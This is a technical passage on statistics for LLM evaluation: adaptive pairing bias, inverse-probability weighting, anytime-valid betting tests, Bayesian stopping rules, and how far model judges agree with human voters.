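Suppose, for example, that judges compare 16 equally good essays by tossing coins, and each round pairs essays with the same number of wins. After four rounds, exactly one essay has four wins, the last against an essay that had won all three of its earlier comparisons. Random pairing would also produce about one essay with four wins, but its opponents would have ordinary records. In a Bradley–Terry fit, an essay's estimated score rises more when it beats apparently strong opponents, so the adaptive schedule pushes the highest and lowest scores further apart.

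*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which examiners compared 150 English essays, once with adaptive pairing and once with random pairing. The combined data also include extra comparisons among some of the essays. The lower rows give the standard deviation of the essays' scores.

| | Adaptive | Random | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
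| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Spread, as first published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Spread, usual correction | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Spread, pairwise correction | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 99% of the time with a spread of 4.65, and 82% of the time with the combined figure of 1.52.

The pairwise correction in the last row adds a tiny fraction of a win and a loss to every pair of essays, including pairs that no examiner compared. This reduces the spread of the adaptive scores to a plausible level, but the same setting shrinks the randomly paired scores too much. Hamilton and Tawn therefore also propose estimating the bias by simulating the whole procedure, including the pairing rule. Correcting for this estimate removed most of the bias in their tests.

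They prove that a given set of votes produces the same maximum-likelihood scores whether the pairing was random or adaptive. But adaptive pairing produces misleading sets of votes more often, and an analyst can't detect this from the fitted scores alone.

One assessment company, Digital Assess, made its scheduling less adaptive because of these concerns, and the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which generally supports the method, also attributes the problem to its adaptive component. Hamilton and Tawn see the move away from adaptive pairing as a loss because adaptive pairing collects more information per comparison.

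The essays had about 14 comparisons each. Models on Arena's text leaderboard average about 43,000, so this small-sample bias should be negligible for most of them. A new model with a few dozen votes is subject to much the same bias as the essays.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

The shop can remove the bias in the two-step example by continuing to test prompts with fewer than ten early wins, but at a lower rate. For example, it could include each of these prompts in each of the remaining 80 comparisons with probability ¼ and count every win in those comparisons as four.

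A prompt that starts with 8 wins out of 20 gets, on average, 20 of the later comparisons and wins 10 of them. The shop records (8 + 10 × 4)/100 = 48%, which is what the prompt would have scored on average if it had received all 80 later comparisons. A plain average would give 18/40 = 45%. Lucky and unlucky starts now receive the same correction, and the recorded rate averages exactly 50% over all runs.

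The general formula, which LMSYS used for Chatbot Arena's table of win probabilities, is

estimated win probability = (1/T) × Σ Hₜ/Pₜ.

T is the total number of votes on all pairs, and the sum runs over the votes on the pair in question. Hₜ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and Pₜ is the rule's probability of choosing this pair at vote t.

The estimate is unbiased because the selection probability cancels out of each vote's expected contribution. Given everything that happened before vote t, the rule picks the pair with probability Pₜ. If it does, the policy wins with probability μ, and a win adds 1/Pₜ to the sum. The expected contribution is therefore Pₜ × μ × 1/Pₜ = μ, so earlier votes can change Pₜ without changing the expected contribution.

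Weighting increases the variance, since one vote's contribution has variance μ/P − μ². In the two-step example, the later comparisons add 4.5 points of standard error if the prompt takes part in all 80, and 11.8 points if it takes part in a quarter of them with fourfold weight. The next table shows an evenly matched pair after 10,000 total votes.

| Selection probability | Weight of a win | 95% margin, basic formula | 95% margin, normalised |
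|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | ±1.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 0.10 | 10 | ±4.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| 0.01 | 100 | ±13.8 points | ±9.8 points |

The normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of T. This introduces a bias that soon becomes negligible, but it prevents an unusually small number of votes on a pair from lowering the estimated win rate. If the selection probability never changes, the estimate equals the plain win rate.

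Weighting loses more precision when selection probabilities change over time. Suppose a pair has a selection probability of 0.20 for the first 5,000 votes and 0.01 for the next 5,000. It gets about 1,050 votes, but each of the last 50 counts as much as 20 of the earlier ones. The weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 190 equally weighted votes, so its margin is ±7.1 points instead of the ±3.0 that 1,050 equally weighted votes would give.

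Weighting is usually not worthwhile for one pair with a thousand votes, because the plain average has almost no bias left. It becomes necessary if the rule's choice of pair depends on the prompt. If the shop's rule compares B with A mostly on refund requests, the plain average reflects preferences on refund requests rather than on the normal mix of messages. Weighting also matters when the analyst combines different pairs into one score.

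### From one pair to a set of scores

For Bradley–Terry scores, LMSYS divides each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability of selecting that pair. In the earlier example with three prompts, B led A by 0.23 when every pair got the same number of votes, but A led when 900 of 1,000 votes compared A with B and each of the other two pairs got 50. Dividing 900 by 0.90 and 50 by 0.05 gives every pair a weighted total of 1,000, so the weighted fit again puts B ahead by 0.23.

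The margin on that lead is about ±0.27, compared with ±0.18 if the shop had divided the 1,000 votes equally. The uneven plan therefore needs more than twice as many votes to estimate the lead as precisely. Weighting makes the estimate measure the intended quantity, but it can't replace the information lost by collecting few votes on some pairs.

### When the normal approximation holds

An unbiased estimate still needs a valid margin of error. The usual margin relies on a central limit theorem, under which the estimate is approximately normally distributed after many votes. For adaptively chosen votes, the theorem holds if three conditions are met, along with the usual technical assumptions.

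1. The analyst knows the selection probability of every recorded vote.
2. Every pair's selection probability always stays above some fixed minimum.
3. The selection probabilities settle down to fixed values as votes accumulate.

LLM-PO in its original form has no such minimum, and its selection probabilities never converge. It always picks the pair furthest behind its target share, so at each step one pair has probability 1 and the others have 0, and which pair that is keeps changing. Its own error guarantee doesn't use weights, but nobody can later reweight its votes to estimate something else. The shop could instead draw pairs at random in proportion to the target shares, with a minimum probability for each pair.

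Selection probabilities need to settle down, a requirement that is easy to overlook. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that standard algorithms can violate it when they rely on a formula that doesn't quite fit. One example is LinUCB, which predicts each option's reward with a linear formula and picks the option with the highest optimistic prediction. If the formula is wrong, LinUCB's choices may keep oscillating, or may settle on different options in different runs. The same pair might then have a selection probability of 0.20 in one run and 0.01 in another. Across runs, the pair's estimates would follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, which is not itself normal.

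Near-ties could cause similar trouble on a leaderboard. If a selection rule favours the current top five models and the fifth and sixth are practically equal, a few votes decide which of those two gets more comparisons.

Guo and Xu recommend rules whose probabilities change smoothly. Suppose two pairs have estimated usefulness of 0.50 and 0.49. A hard rule with some exploration might give the first pair 90% of the votes and the second 10%, then reverse the shares as soon as the estimates cross. A Boltzmann rule chooses each pair with probability proportional to e^(usefulness/temperature). At a temperature of 0.1, it gives the pairs 52% and 48%, and a small change in the estimates changes these shares only slightly. However, a smoother rule loses some efficiency because it concentrates less on the pairs that look most useful.

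### Ten models and four selection rules

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent and colleagues measured how leaving out the weights affects the coverage of confidence intervals. They used the same ten models as in their test of finding the best model, and the same reward model in place of voters. They ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 votes each, built 90% intervals for the 45 differences between the models' Bradley–Terry scores, and reported the worst coverage among the 45.

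Every rule chose a pair uniformly at random one time in ten. The table shows how each rule chose pairs the rest of the time. The vote counts are approximate and follow from the rules' definitions.

| Rule | Votes on the most and least favoured pairs | Lowest coverage, unweighted | Lowest coverage, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: pairs among the current top five | 920 and 22 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
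| Uncertainty: pairs with similar scores | Depends on the scores | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Arena's 2025 rule (a variant): top three models count triple | 750 and 100 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Arena's 2024 rule: pairs whose intervals would shrink most | About 220 for all | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The weighted results are about as good as they could be. Even if all 45 intervals had a true coverage of 0.90, the lowest measured coverage would probably be about 0.88 after 1,000 trials.

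Arena's 2024 rule samples almost uniformly, so the weights are nearly equal and leaving them out did little harm. The same rule saved only 5% of the votes when LMSYS used it to estimate scores.

The other rules' low coverage probably comes mainly from the problem in the three-prompt example, where an unweighted fit estimates different scores. A nominal 90% interval covers the true value only 40% of the time if its centre is off by 1.9 standard errors. If such a shift explains the greedy rule's result, collecting more votes would lower coverage further. Four times as many would halve the standard error, so the same shift would equal 3.8 standard errors and coverage would fall to about 2%.

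Valid intervals can still be wide. Under the greedy rule, the weighted intervals for the scores had an average width of 0.34, or 59 Elo points. The estimated ranking matched the true one in 29% of trials.

The test also gave the method favourable conditions. The selection probabilities were known exactly, the voters' tastes never changed, and the analyst looked at the intervals only once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. Its ten models formed only 45 pairs. With Arena's 427 models, drawing the pair uniformly at random for one vote in ten would have given each pair only about ten exploratory votes out of the 9.2 million cast so far.

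### Pairs that fade out

Sargent and colleagues also prove that the error in every win probability can shrink at the usual rate of 1/√T only if exploration continues. If the probability of selecting a pair falls towards zero while its votes remain noisy, no estimator that is stable under small changes in the voters' preferences can achieve this rate for that pair.

LLM-PO's forced exploration with c = 1 guarantees each pair only √T votes.

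| Total votes | Margin with √T votes on the pair | Margin with 1% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 point |

The estimate in the middle column still improves, but halving its error takes 16 times as many votes rather than four times as many. Guo and Xu show that intervals can still be valid in such cases if the inverse probabilities grow regularly enough. The intervals for the neglected options then narrow more slowly.

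Finding the best policy has no such requirement. In the earlier four-prompt example, the shop can name B as the best without any votes comparing A with C. To estimate from its votes how often customers prefer A to C, however, it would need a formula that links the pairs.

A little exploration gives every pair some votes without adding many to the total, but it doesn't provide much precision. If the shop draws one comparison in ten uniformly from the six pairs, the minimum total rises from 680 to at most about 760. A against C then gets about 13 votes, for a margin of ±28 points. With twelve prompts and 10,000 votes, the same policy guarantees each of the 66 pairs about 15 votes. A shop that needs all the win probabilities should sample the pairs more evenly from the start.

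### Narrow intervals on a fixed budget

The label-collection rule by Frauen and colleagues is meant for an evaluator who wants scores with narrow intervals rather than a single winner. Let w be the contribution of a pair to the variance of the scores if the evaluator always collects its vote. It is large if judges often disagree about the pair and if the pair's win probability strongly affects the scores. Collecting the vote with probability π raises the contribution to w/π and costs cπ on average, where c is the price of the comparison. Minimising the total variance within the budget gives

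π = √(w/(λc)),

with λ set so that the expected spending equals the budget. The rule then raises any probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum and cuts any above 1 to 1.

Suppose two pairs have the same w, one costs 1 unit and the other 4, and the shop can spend an average of 0.6 units per message. Under the rule, the shop collects the cheaper comparison with probability 0.20 and the more expensive one with probability 0.10, so the total variance is w/0.20 + w/0.10 = 15w. With equal probabilities of 0.12, the same budget would give a variance of 16.7w. The rule therefore reduces variance by only about 10% even with a fourfold difference in price, which fits the small and uncertain gains in the experiment.

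The evaluator needs rough win probabilities before starting, either from earlier votes or from a model judge. Under the rule, the evaluator makes a separate random draw for every pair on each message, so one message can produce several comparisons or none. This suits a company with a file of messages and paid reviewers better than a public site where a visitor compares two replies to one prompt.

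The minimum protects against bad initial estimates. If a pilot wrongly suggests that A beats D 99% of the time, the formula for average win rates would collect very few votes on that pair, and the mistake might go uncorrected. Frauen and colleagues suggest collecting some votes at random as a further safeguard. They also warn that very small selection probabilities make weighted estimates unstable. An analyst can cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

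Their interval theory assumes that the collection rule stays fixed while votes come in. A team that updates the rule after every batch also needs to satisfy the conditions for adaptive selection.

### What a platform must record

To make its votes reusable, a platform should store the prompt, the pair, the outcome and the pair's selection probability at the time of each comparison. Guo and Xu's method takes exactly these four inputs. The platform should also record the exact version of each policy and the list of policies available at the time, because adding a policy changes every pair's selection probability.

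The stored probability has to include every way the rule could have chosen the pair. Suppose the shop picks B against A nine times out of ten and otherwise draws one of six pairs at random. The selection probability of B against A is then 0.90 + 0.10/6 = 0.917, even when the random draw produces that pair. A program that logs 0.017 in that case would give the vote 55 times the correct weight.

Outsiders can't fully correct for a platform's choice of comparisons without the selection probabilities. Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed proprietary models in more comparisons than open-weight ones. Anyone refitting the scores from released votes needs to know how large this difference was and how it changed over time. Frauen and colleagues' method can estimate missing selection probabilities from the data, but only if the recorded information explains the platform's choices. A platform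 that has kept its code and complete vote history can usually recompute the probabilities instead.

The shop should also record comparisons that ended without a vote. Suppose prompt B writes long replies, and impatient customers leave without voting when they see one. The remaining voters like long replies more than the average customer does, which biases the result towards B. The shop knows the exact probability of showing each pair, but not the probability that a customer stays to vote, which may depend on which reply the customer would have preferred. Weighting by the selection probability therefore does not remove the bias. A log of the abandoned comparisons would at least show how large the problem could be.

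## Whether collection can stop as soon as the answer looks clear

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at the results, after a number of votes chosen in advance. In practice, people watch the tally as votes arrive, stop when one policy seems clearly ahead and continue when the result is close. Zhou, Ye and colleagues, in *CELEUS*, warn that an interval's claimed 95% coverage can fail when evaluators keep updating the interval and use it to decide when to stop.

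### Every look is another chance to be wrong

Suppose customers like prompts A and B equally, and the shop tests for a difference at the 5% significance level at evenly spaced points during the voting, stopping at the first significant result.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of announcing a false winner | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 32% |

Neighbouring checks share most of their votes, so their risks of declaring a false winner don't simply add up. But the overall risk keeps growing, and with no limit on the number of votes, a false winner is certain to appear eventually. The shop also stops just when luck has exaggerated the gap between the prompts. After 100 votes, a prompt needs a win rate of about 60% to be significantly ahead, so a shop that stops there will report at least that rate for a prompt that is no better than the other.

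Khosravi and Huo measured how repeated checking affects a whole ranking. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and inspected the ranking 200 times. Each time, they computed standard rank intervals by testing all 30 ordered pairs of models, with a correction for the number of tests. At a nominal error rate of 5%, at least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% of runs with an exact test and 51% with a normal approximation. With a single planned look, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, respectively.

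The approximation probably does worse because it is inaccurate at the earliest looks. With it, A counts as better than B after ten questions if A got five right that B got wrong, and B got none right that A got wrong. If the models were equally good, five such disagreements would all favour A one time in 32, which is far too often for a test that has to allow for comparisons between 30 pairs.

Error rates are highest when models are exactly tied. When none of the six models were tied but some differed by only 0.4 percentage points, the error rates were 5% and 12%. On real results from 20 leading models, the repeatedly checked intervals were wrong in at most 4% of random question orders, apart from one case where the test didn't suit the scores. Repeated checking is therefore riskiest for near-ties, where adaptive selection collects most of its votes.

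### Betting on the next vote

Some tests stay valid however often the evaluator looks. A common way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that B is better than A. Before each vote, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current capital on B. A win for B multiplies the capital by 1 + λ, and a win for A multiplies it by 1 − λ. If B's win probability is μ, the expected multiplier is

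1 + λ(2μ − 1).

The null hypothesis is that B is no better than A, so that μ is at most one half. The expected multiplier is then at most 1, and the capital cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into an error guarantee:

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Under the null hypothesis, the average final capital is still at most 1. If more than one gambler in 20 reached 20, their capital alone would push the average above 1. The shop can therefore check the capital after every vote and announce that B is better as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false announcement. Statisticians call this kind of capital process an e-process.

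Now suppose B really wins 60% of votes and the stake is 0.2. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per vote. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 150 votes. With six policies there are 30 ordered pairs, and dividing the 5% among them raises the required capital to 600. Since ln 600 is about 6.4, this takes about 320 votes. A threshold 30 times higher only doubles the votes because the capital grows exponentially. Even with the 181,902 ordered pairs among Arena's 427 text models, the same pair would need only about 750.

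The growth rate of 0.0201 is the same d(0.60, ½) from the floor on the number of comparisons. A stake of 2μ − 1 achieves this rate, which is the highest for any fixed stake. But the shop doesn't know μ, and a stake that is too large can ruin the test. At a win probability of 0.55, for example, a stake of 0.2 makes the capital slowly shrink. Khosravi and Huo avoid relying on one stake by averaging the capital of five gamblers, who stake 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5.

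| Win probability | Best stake | Votes to reach 20 | Votes to reach 600 | Votes to reach 20 with the five stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 23 | 49 | 32 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 150 | 320 | 210 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 600 | 1,280 | 840 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 15,000 | 32,000 | 31,000 |

All five gamblers lose money in the long run if the win probability is below about 0.5075. The two-point lead at the top of Arena's ranking in September 2026 implied a win probability of 0.503, so a test with these stakes could run forever without confirming it. Adding smaller stakes would fix this but would make the test slightly slower for larger gaps.

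Bets can also be used to build intervals. Hsu and Shekhar build their always-valid intervals by testing every possible value of a model's accuracy and keeping those that the evidence has not yet ruled out.

### SERPANT and pairwise votes

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to votes between language models. Its method, SERPANT, keeps an e-process for each pair and controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of ever making a false claim about any pair. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT tests each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs at level α/(M(M − 1)), the same correction that gave the threshold of 600.

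SERPANT chooses pairs adaptively, as in a tournament, and concentrates on models that are hard and important to tell apart. The bets remain valid because, whichever pair comes next, a bet on a policy that is no better than its opponent can't gain on average, and the capital for every other pair doesn't change. The test doesn't need inverse-probability weighting, provided the choice of pair doesn't depend on the prompt.

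Gu and colleagues describe the savings in human votes as substantial. Such savings can arise when, for example, six policies are ranked so that each beats the one below it 60% of the time. Confirming the five neighbouring pairs takes about 5 × 320 = 1,600 votes. A uniform plan would need 320 votes for each of the 15 pairs, or 4,800 in total, to resolve the same five.

In the cheaper plan, SERPANT infers the results for the ten remaining pairs by transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it concludes that A beats C. If preferences form a cycle, this conclusion can be false even though both tested claims are true. A team that cares about one particular pair should therefore test it directly.

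SERPANT can also look for the best k models instead of a full ranking, which lets collection stop sooner.

### Rank sets for shared questions

Khosravi and Huo's own method is for fixed test sets, where every model answers the same questions. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. For every ordering of the models, including those with ties, the method averages the capital of the gamblers who could not expect to profit if that ordering were true. It discards the ordering when this average reaches 20. It reports only conclusions that hold in every remaining ordering, such as "model A ranks second or third".

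The number of possible orderings grows from 13 for three models to 545,835 for eight, so the method uses a shortcut or integer programming for larger sets. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks at the data, 1.6% of runs produced a false statement.

The tests on real data used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed 86% of the true pairwise differences among all the models, but only 50% of those among the top 20, which are close in performance. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a smaller science test, it had confirmed none of the differences among the top 20.

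The evaluator can also stop testing each model as soon as that model's status is clear. Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation this way, because most models were far from third place. In a simulation with 20 models, stopping each one individually took 22% of the full evaluation, while stopping them all together took 84%.

None of this carries over directly to pairwise votes. Models can always be ranked by their average scores on a test set, but pairwise win probabilities can form a cycle, which leaves no true ranking for the intervals to contain. The method also requires every model still under test to answer every question, in an order that doesn't depend on the results, which rules out choosing the next question adaptively.

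### LLM-PO's two thresholds

Hu and colleagues have a narrower aim than SERPANT: naming one best policy with error probability at most δ. In their proof, LLM-PO stops once its evidence exceeds

ln(C t² (ln(1/δ))^(2P + 1) / δ),

where t is the number of comparisons so far, P is the number of pairs and C is a constant. The exponent 2P + 1 makes the threshold grow with the number of pairs, because the proof allows for estimation errors in all of them at once.

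The earlier figure of about 290 for 120 pairs assumed C = 1, but the proof holds only if C is large enough. For 120 pairs, the proof's condition on C gives a threshold above 1,500. Reaching it would take more than a million comparisons, even with the ideal shares of votes.

The experiments used a different threshold,

2 ln((ln t + 1)/δ),

which is about 10.6 after 10,000 comparisons. Hu and colleagues state that theory does not directly justify it. At each procedure's average stopping time, the share of runs with the right winner was significantly above 95%.

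That is encouraging but weaker than a guarantee, because accuracy at the average stopping time is not the same as accuracy when each run stops. A run may stop early because lucky votes made the wrong policy look clearly best, and by the average stopping time more votes would have corrected many of those mistakes. The result also comes from 200 runs on one set of win probabilities, whereas the guarantee has to hold for any set. The four tasks on a real model don't test the rule because Hu and colleagues capped them at 60 or 90 comparisons.

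Pairwise bets give a proven rule with a lower threshold. With K policies, the shop drops a policy once any opponent's capital against it reaches (K − 1)/δ, and stops when one policy remains. If one policy truly beats all the others, the rule fails only if some opponent's capital against that policy reaches the threshold. Each of the K − 1 opponents has at most a δ/(K − 1) chance of reaching it, so the total risk is at most δ.

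For 16 policies and a δ of 5%, the required capital is 300, which has a logarithm of 5.7. Spreading the money over five stakes adds at most 1.6, for a total of 7.3. This is roughly comparable with LLM-PO's 10.6, because the logarithm of a well-placed bet grows at about the same rate as LLM-PO's evidence. Betting therefore avoids the choice between a proven threshold that requires a million comparisons and a convenient one without a proof, although Hu and colleagues did not test it.

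### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each win probability is before any votes, and updates it after every vote. The updated distribution, called the posterior, depends on the votes but not on why they were collected. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that the posterior therefore stays valid when earlier results determine what to test next.

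One method gives each prompt on a fixed list its own probability of a certain outcome, such as a judge preferring model A's reply. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the outcome occurs r times in n tries, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The evaluator wants to know how many prompts have a probability above some cutoff, so they generate the next reply for the prompt expected to most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

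This method needed over 50% fewer replies than spreading them evenly on MT-Bench, where a judge compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-nano on 80 prompts. It needed 43–44% fewer on two sets of agent tasks. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, it gained little because the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt.

These savings apply to a question about a fixed list. The shop could use the method to count the stored messages on which prompt B usually wins. But to estimate B's win probability among all customers, it would learn more from new messages than from repeated replies to old ones.

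A valid posterior does not limit how often one of two equal policies is declared better. Suppose the shop starts with a flat prior, under which every win probability is equally plausible, and stops once it is 95% sure which prompt is better. Four straight wins for B raise the probability that B is better to 31/32, or 97%, so the shop stops. If customers like the prompts equally, the first four votes all go the same way one time in eight, so the error rate is already 12.5% after four votes, and it rises with every further check.

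A Bayesian would reply that a flat prior treats huge differences between prompts as common. If the shop's experiments did involve such differences, 97% of the prompts that won four straight votes would be better. But twelve system prompts on one base model are probably much alike. A prior of Beta(50, 50), which puts most win probabilities between 40% and 60%, gives B only a 65% chance of being better after the same four votes. A Bayesian stopping rule is therefore only as reliable as its prior, which a company can estimate sensibly from records of many past experiments but a team running its first experiment must largely guess.

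The same caution applies to other rules that stop on a model's own estimate of uncertainty. In the system described in pairwiseLLM's software guide, *adaptive pairing*, a fast rating method picks the pairs and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model determines when to stop, so the stopping decision also depends on the Bradley–Terry formula. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) tests models on scored items and reports that adaptive stopping used 32% fewer items and cost 42% less than fixed-length adaptive testing. These figures measure only the saving, so a team would have to check the error rate separately.

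### The price in votes

For a single pair of prompts, a test that allows looks at any time can use fewer votes on average than a test with one planned look. Suppose one prompt has a true win probability of 0.60 against the other. A one-sided test with a single look at the 5% significance level needs about 150 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A betting test with the best stake must allow up to about 220 votes for the same chance, but it often stops early and uses only about 130 on average. If the prompts are equally good, it usually runs to the maximum.

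Being able to stop at any time takes more extra votes when the shop wants a precise estimate. After 1,000 votes on an evenly matched pair, an ordinary 95% interval has a margin of ±3.1 points. An interval that stays valid no matter how often the shop checks the results, built by a common method and tuned for that number of votes, has a margin of about ±4.8 points. Narrowing it to ±3.1 would take about 2.4 times as many votes.

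Finding the best of several policies falls in between. In the earlier example with four prompts, any procedure needs at least 680 comparisons on average. The elimination rule with bets requires capital of 3/0.05 = 60. The shop needs about 1,050 comparisons to reach that capital if it already knows the right pairs and stakes, and more if it has to learn them.

Khosravi and Huo found that, on shared questions, their method confirms fewer differences than standard intervals early in a test, but the gap mostly disappears as the test proceeds. A quarter of the way through TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their method had confirmed 19% of the differences among the 395 models, compared with 35% for the standard intervals. In a simulation with two pairs of tied models, it had confirmed an average of 12.79 of the 13 true differences after 2,000 questions, compared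 with 12.98 for the standard intervals.

A small experiment can contain too little evidence to settle a comparison. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared ways of running Qwen2.5 models under a time limit, such as giving one answer or sampling several. The leading method varied by task and deadline, but no comparison reached a capital of 20, let alone the 1,440 needed after correcting for all the comparisons. The highest capital was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two policies' results differed on only three of 120 prompts. Staking all the capital on each of those three prompts and winning every time would have raised it only to 8.

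Checking the results at scheduled points, as clinical trials do, requires fewer extra votes than checking after every vote. With five evenly spaced checks, a team can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a lead of 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96. This raises the maximum number of votes by about 23%, from 780 to about 960 for detecting a win probability of 0.55. The team has to fix the schedule beforehand, and testing several pairs still requires a further correction.

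### When the policies or prompts change

Dropping a policy during collection is safe if the decision depends only on results seen so far, and the gambler's capital then stops changing. Adding a policy is harder because it creates new pairs, each with its own chance of a false claim. For this reason, Khosravi and Huo's rank sets require a fixed list of models. Khosravi and Huo mention dividing the allowed error in advance between present and future models as one way to handle additions.

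Pairwise bets need few extra votes to hold this reserve. If the shop starts with six prompts and saves half of its 5% error allowance for prompts added later, the required capital for the original pairs rises from 600 to 1,200. At a win probability of 0.60, that adds about 34 votes per pair. The shop can't claim an overall error rate of 5% if it tests six prompts at the full 5%, sees which one leads, and then adds six more at another 5%.

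Updating a hosted model creates a new policy, even if the model's name stays the same. The capital built up before the update is evidence about the old version, so testing a claim about the new version requires new bets, with the capital reset to 1.

Changes in the prompts can mislead a betting test even when the policies stay fixed. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons on parcel questions and 30% on refund requests, and the two types are equally common, so the policies are tied overall. If the parcel questions all arrive first, a gambler staking 0.2 on A will typically reach 20 after about 50 votes, and the shop will announce that A is better before it has seen any refund requests. A shop with a stored file of messages can prevent this by shuffling them before it starts. With live traffic, it can't shuffle messages that haven't arrived, so it should collect votes for at least one full business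 cycle, such as a week, before acting on a result.

Votes may also depend on one another. Gao and colleagues show in simulations that treating questions as a stream of independent, interchangeable items can lead to too many false claims when models have opposite strengths on different questions or when several scores come from the same conversation. Their method, BB-EDGE, repeats the whole test set and groups dependent questions into blocks. Each block's stake is proportional to its share of the test, so an advantage on one type of question can't count for more than its share. On GSM8K, BB-EDGE confirmed 41 of the 45 differences among ten models after two complete runs.

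The guarantee still requires the runs to be independent. Gao and colleagues warn that using different random seeds is not enough if the runs share a cache or a source of randomness in the judge. For the shop, ten votes from one customer's conversation should count as one bet on their average, since a customer who liked B's first reply will probably like the next nine.

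## Whether model judges can stand in for human voters

Stopping rules and confidence intervals apply only to the model judge's preferences, so its votes are useful to the shop only to the extent that those preferences match customers' preferences.

The first reason to use a model anyway is price. At the illustrative rates of $0.50 per human vote and $0.01 per model verdict, the 51,500 comparisons that cover all 66 pairs of the shop's prompts would cost $25,750 with people and $515 with a model. The difference is greater for expert work. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade one comparison. With a model, the shop can also judge a thirteenth prompt next month by the same standard as the first twelve, as long as it keeps the same version of the judge and the same instructions.

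### Agreement with people

Model judges became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed them as a cheaper way to grade open-ended answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports 85% agreement between the judges and MT-Bench's experts. According to *MindTailor* (2026), two experts agreed with each other about 81% of the time when neither called a tie.

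More recent measurements cover harder and more varied work. *GDPval* trained a grader to imitate its experts' comparisons. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and a model check responses for breaches of a rubric. *MKA* (2026) had both check professional work against objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was right. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared marks for business cases and counted how often two marks were within ten percentage points of each other.

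| Evaluation | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 66% | 71% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | 40% | 46.7% |

In all four, the model agrees with people nearly as often as people agree with each other, but a judge can do better than that. Suppose 70% of people prefer B's reply to a certain message. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Leaving ties aside, such a judge would agree with *GDPval*'s experts on 71% to 82% of comparisons, depending on how their disagreements are spread. The grader's 66% is therefore 5 to 16 points below this ideal, compared with five points below human agreement. A small gap in agreement can also be a large relative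 difference in disagreement. On *MKA*'s objective criteria, the model disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times the 0.2% on which people disagreed with each other.

Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, agreed with one another on 69% to 73% of items, but their majority vote matched people less well than one small model trained on human preferences did. Polling more models averages out their individual biases but not the ones they share. Repeatability is even weaker evidence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel.

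### Testing whether a model can join the panel

A company with a panel of reviewers can test whether a model could replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each reviewer in turn, using a paired test across items to see whether the model represents the rest of the panel better than that reviewer does. The model may replace the reviewers if it wins at least half of these comparisons after a correction for multiple testing.

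That design requires every reviewer to judge the same items, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly resampling the items, drawing a few human judgments of each, and swapping one of them for the model's. If members of the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as members of the all-human panels do, within a set margin, the test supports replacing a human reviewer with the model. About 100 items are often enough.

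Passing either test shows that the model's individual verdicts are acceptable, but not that the model will rank two close policies correctly.

### Why agreement does not settle the ranking

Two model judges can agree with human voters equally often and still pick different winners. Suppose people prefer B to A on 55 of 100 messages, and each judge agrees with them on 90. The first judge switches five verdicts from B to A and five from A to B, so B still wins 55. The second switches eight from B to A and two from A to B, so B wins only 49 and loses the comparison.

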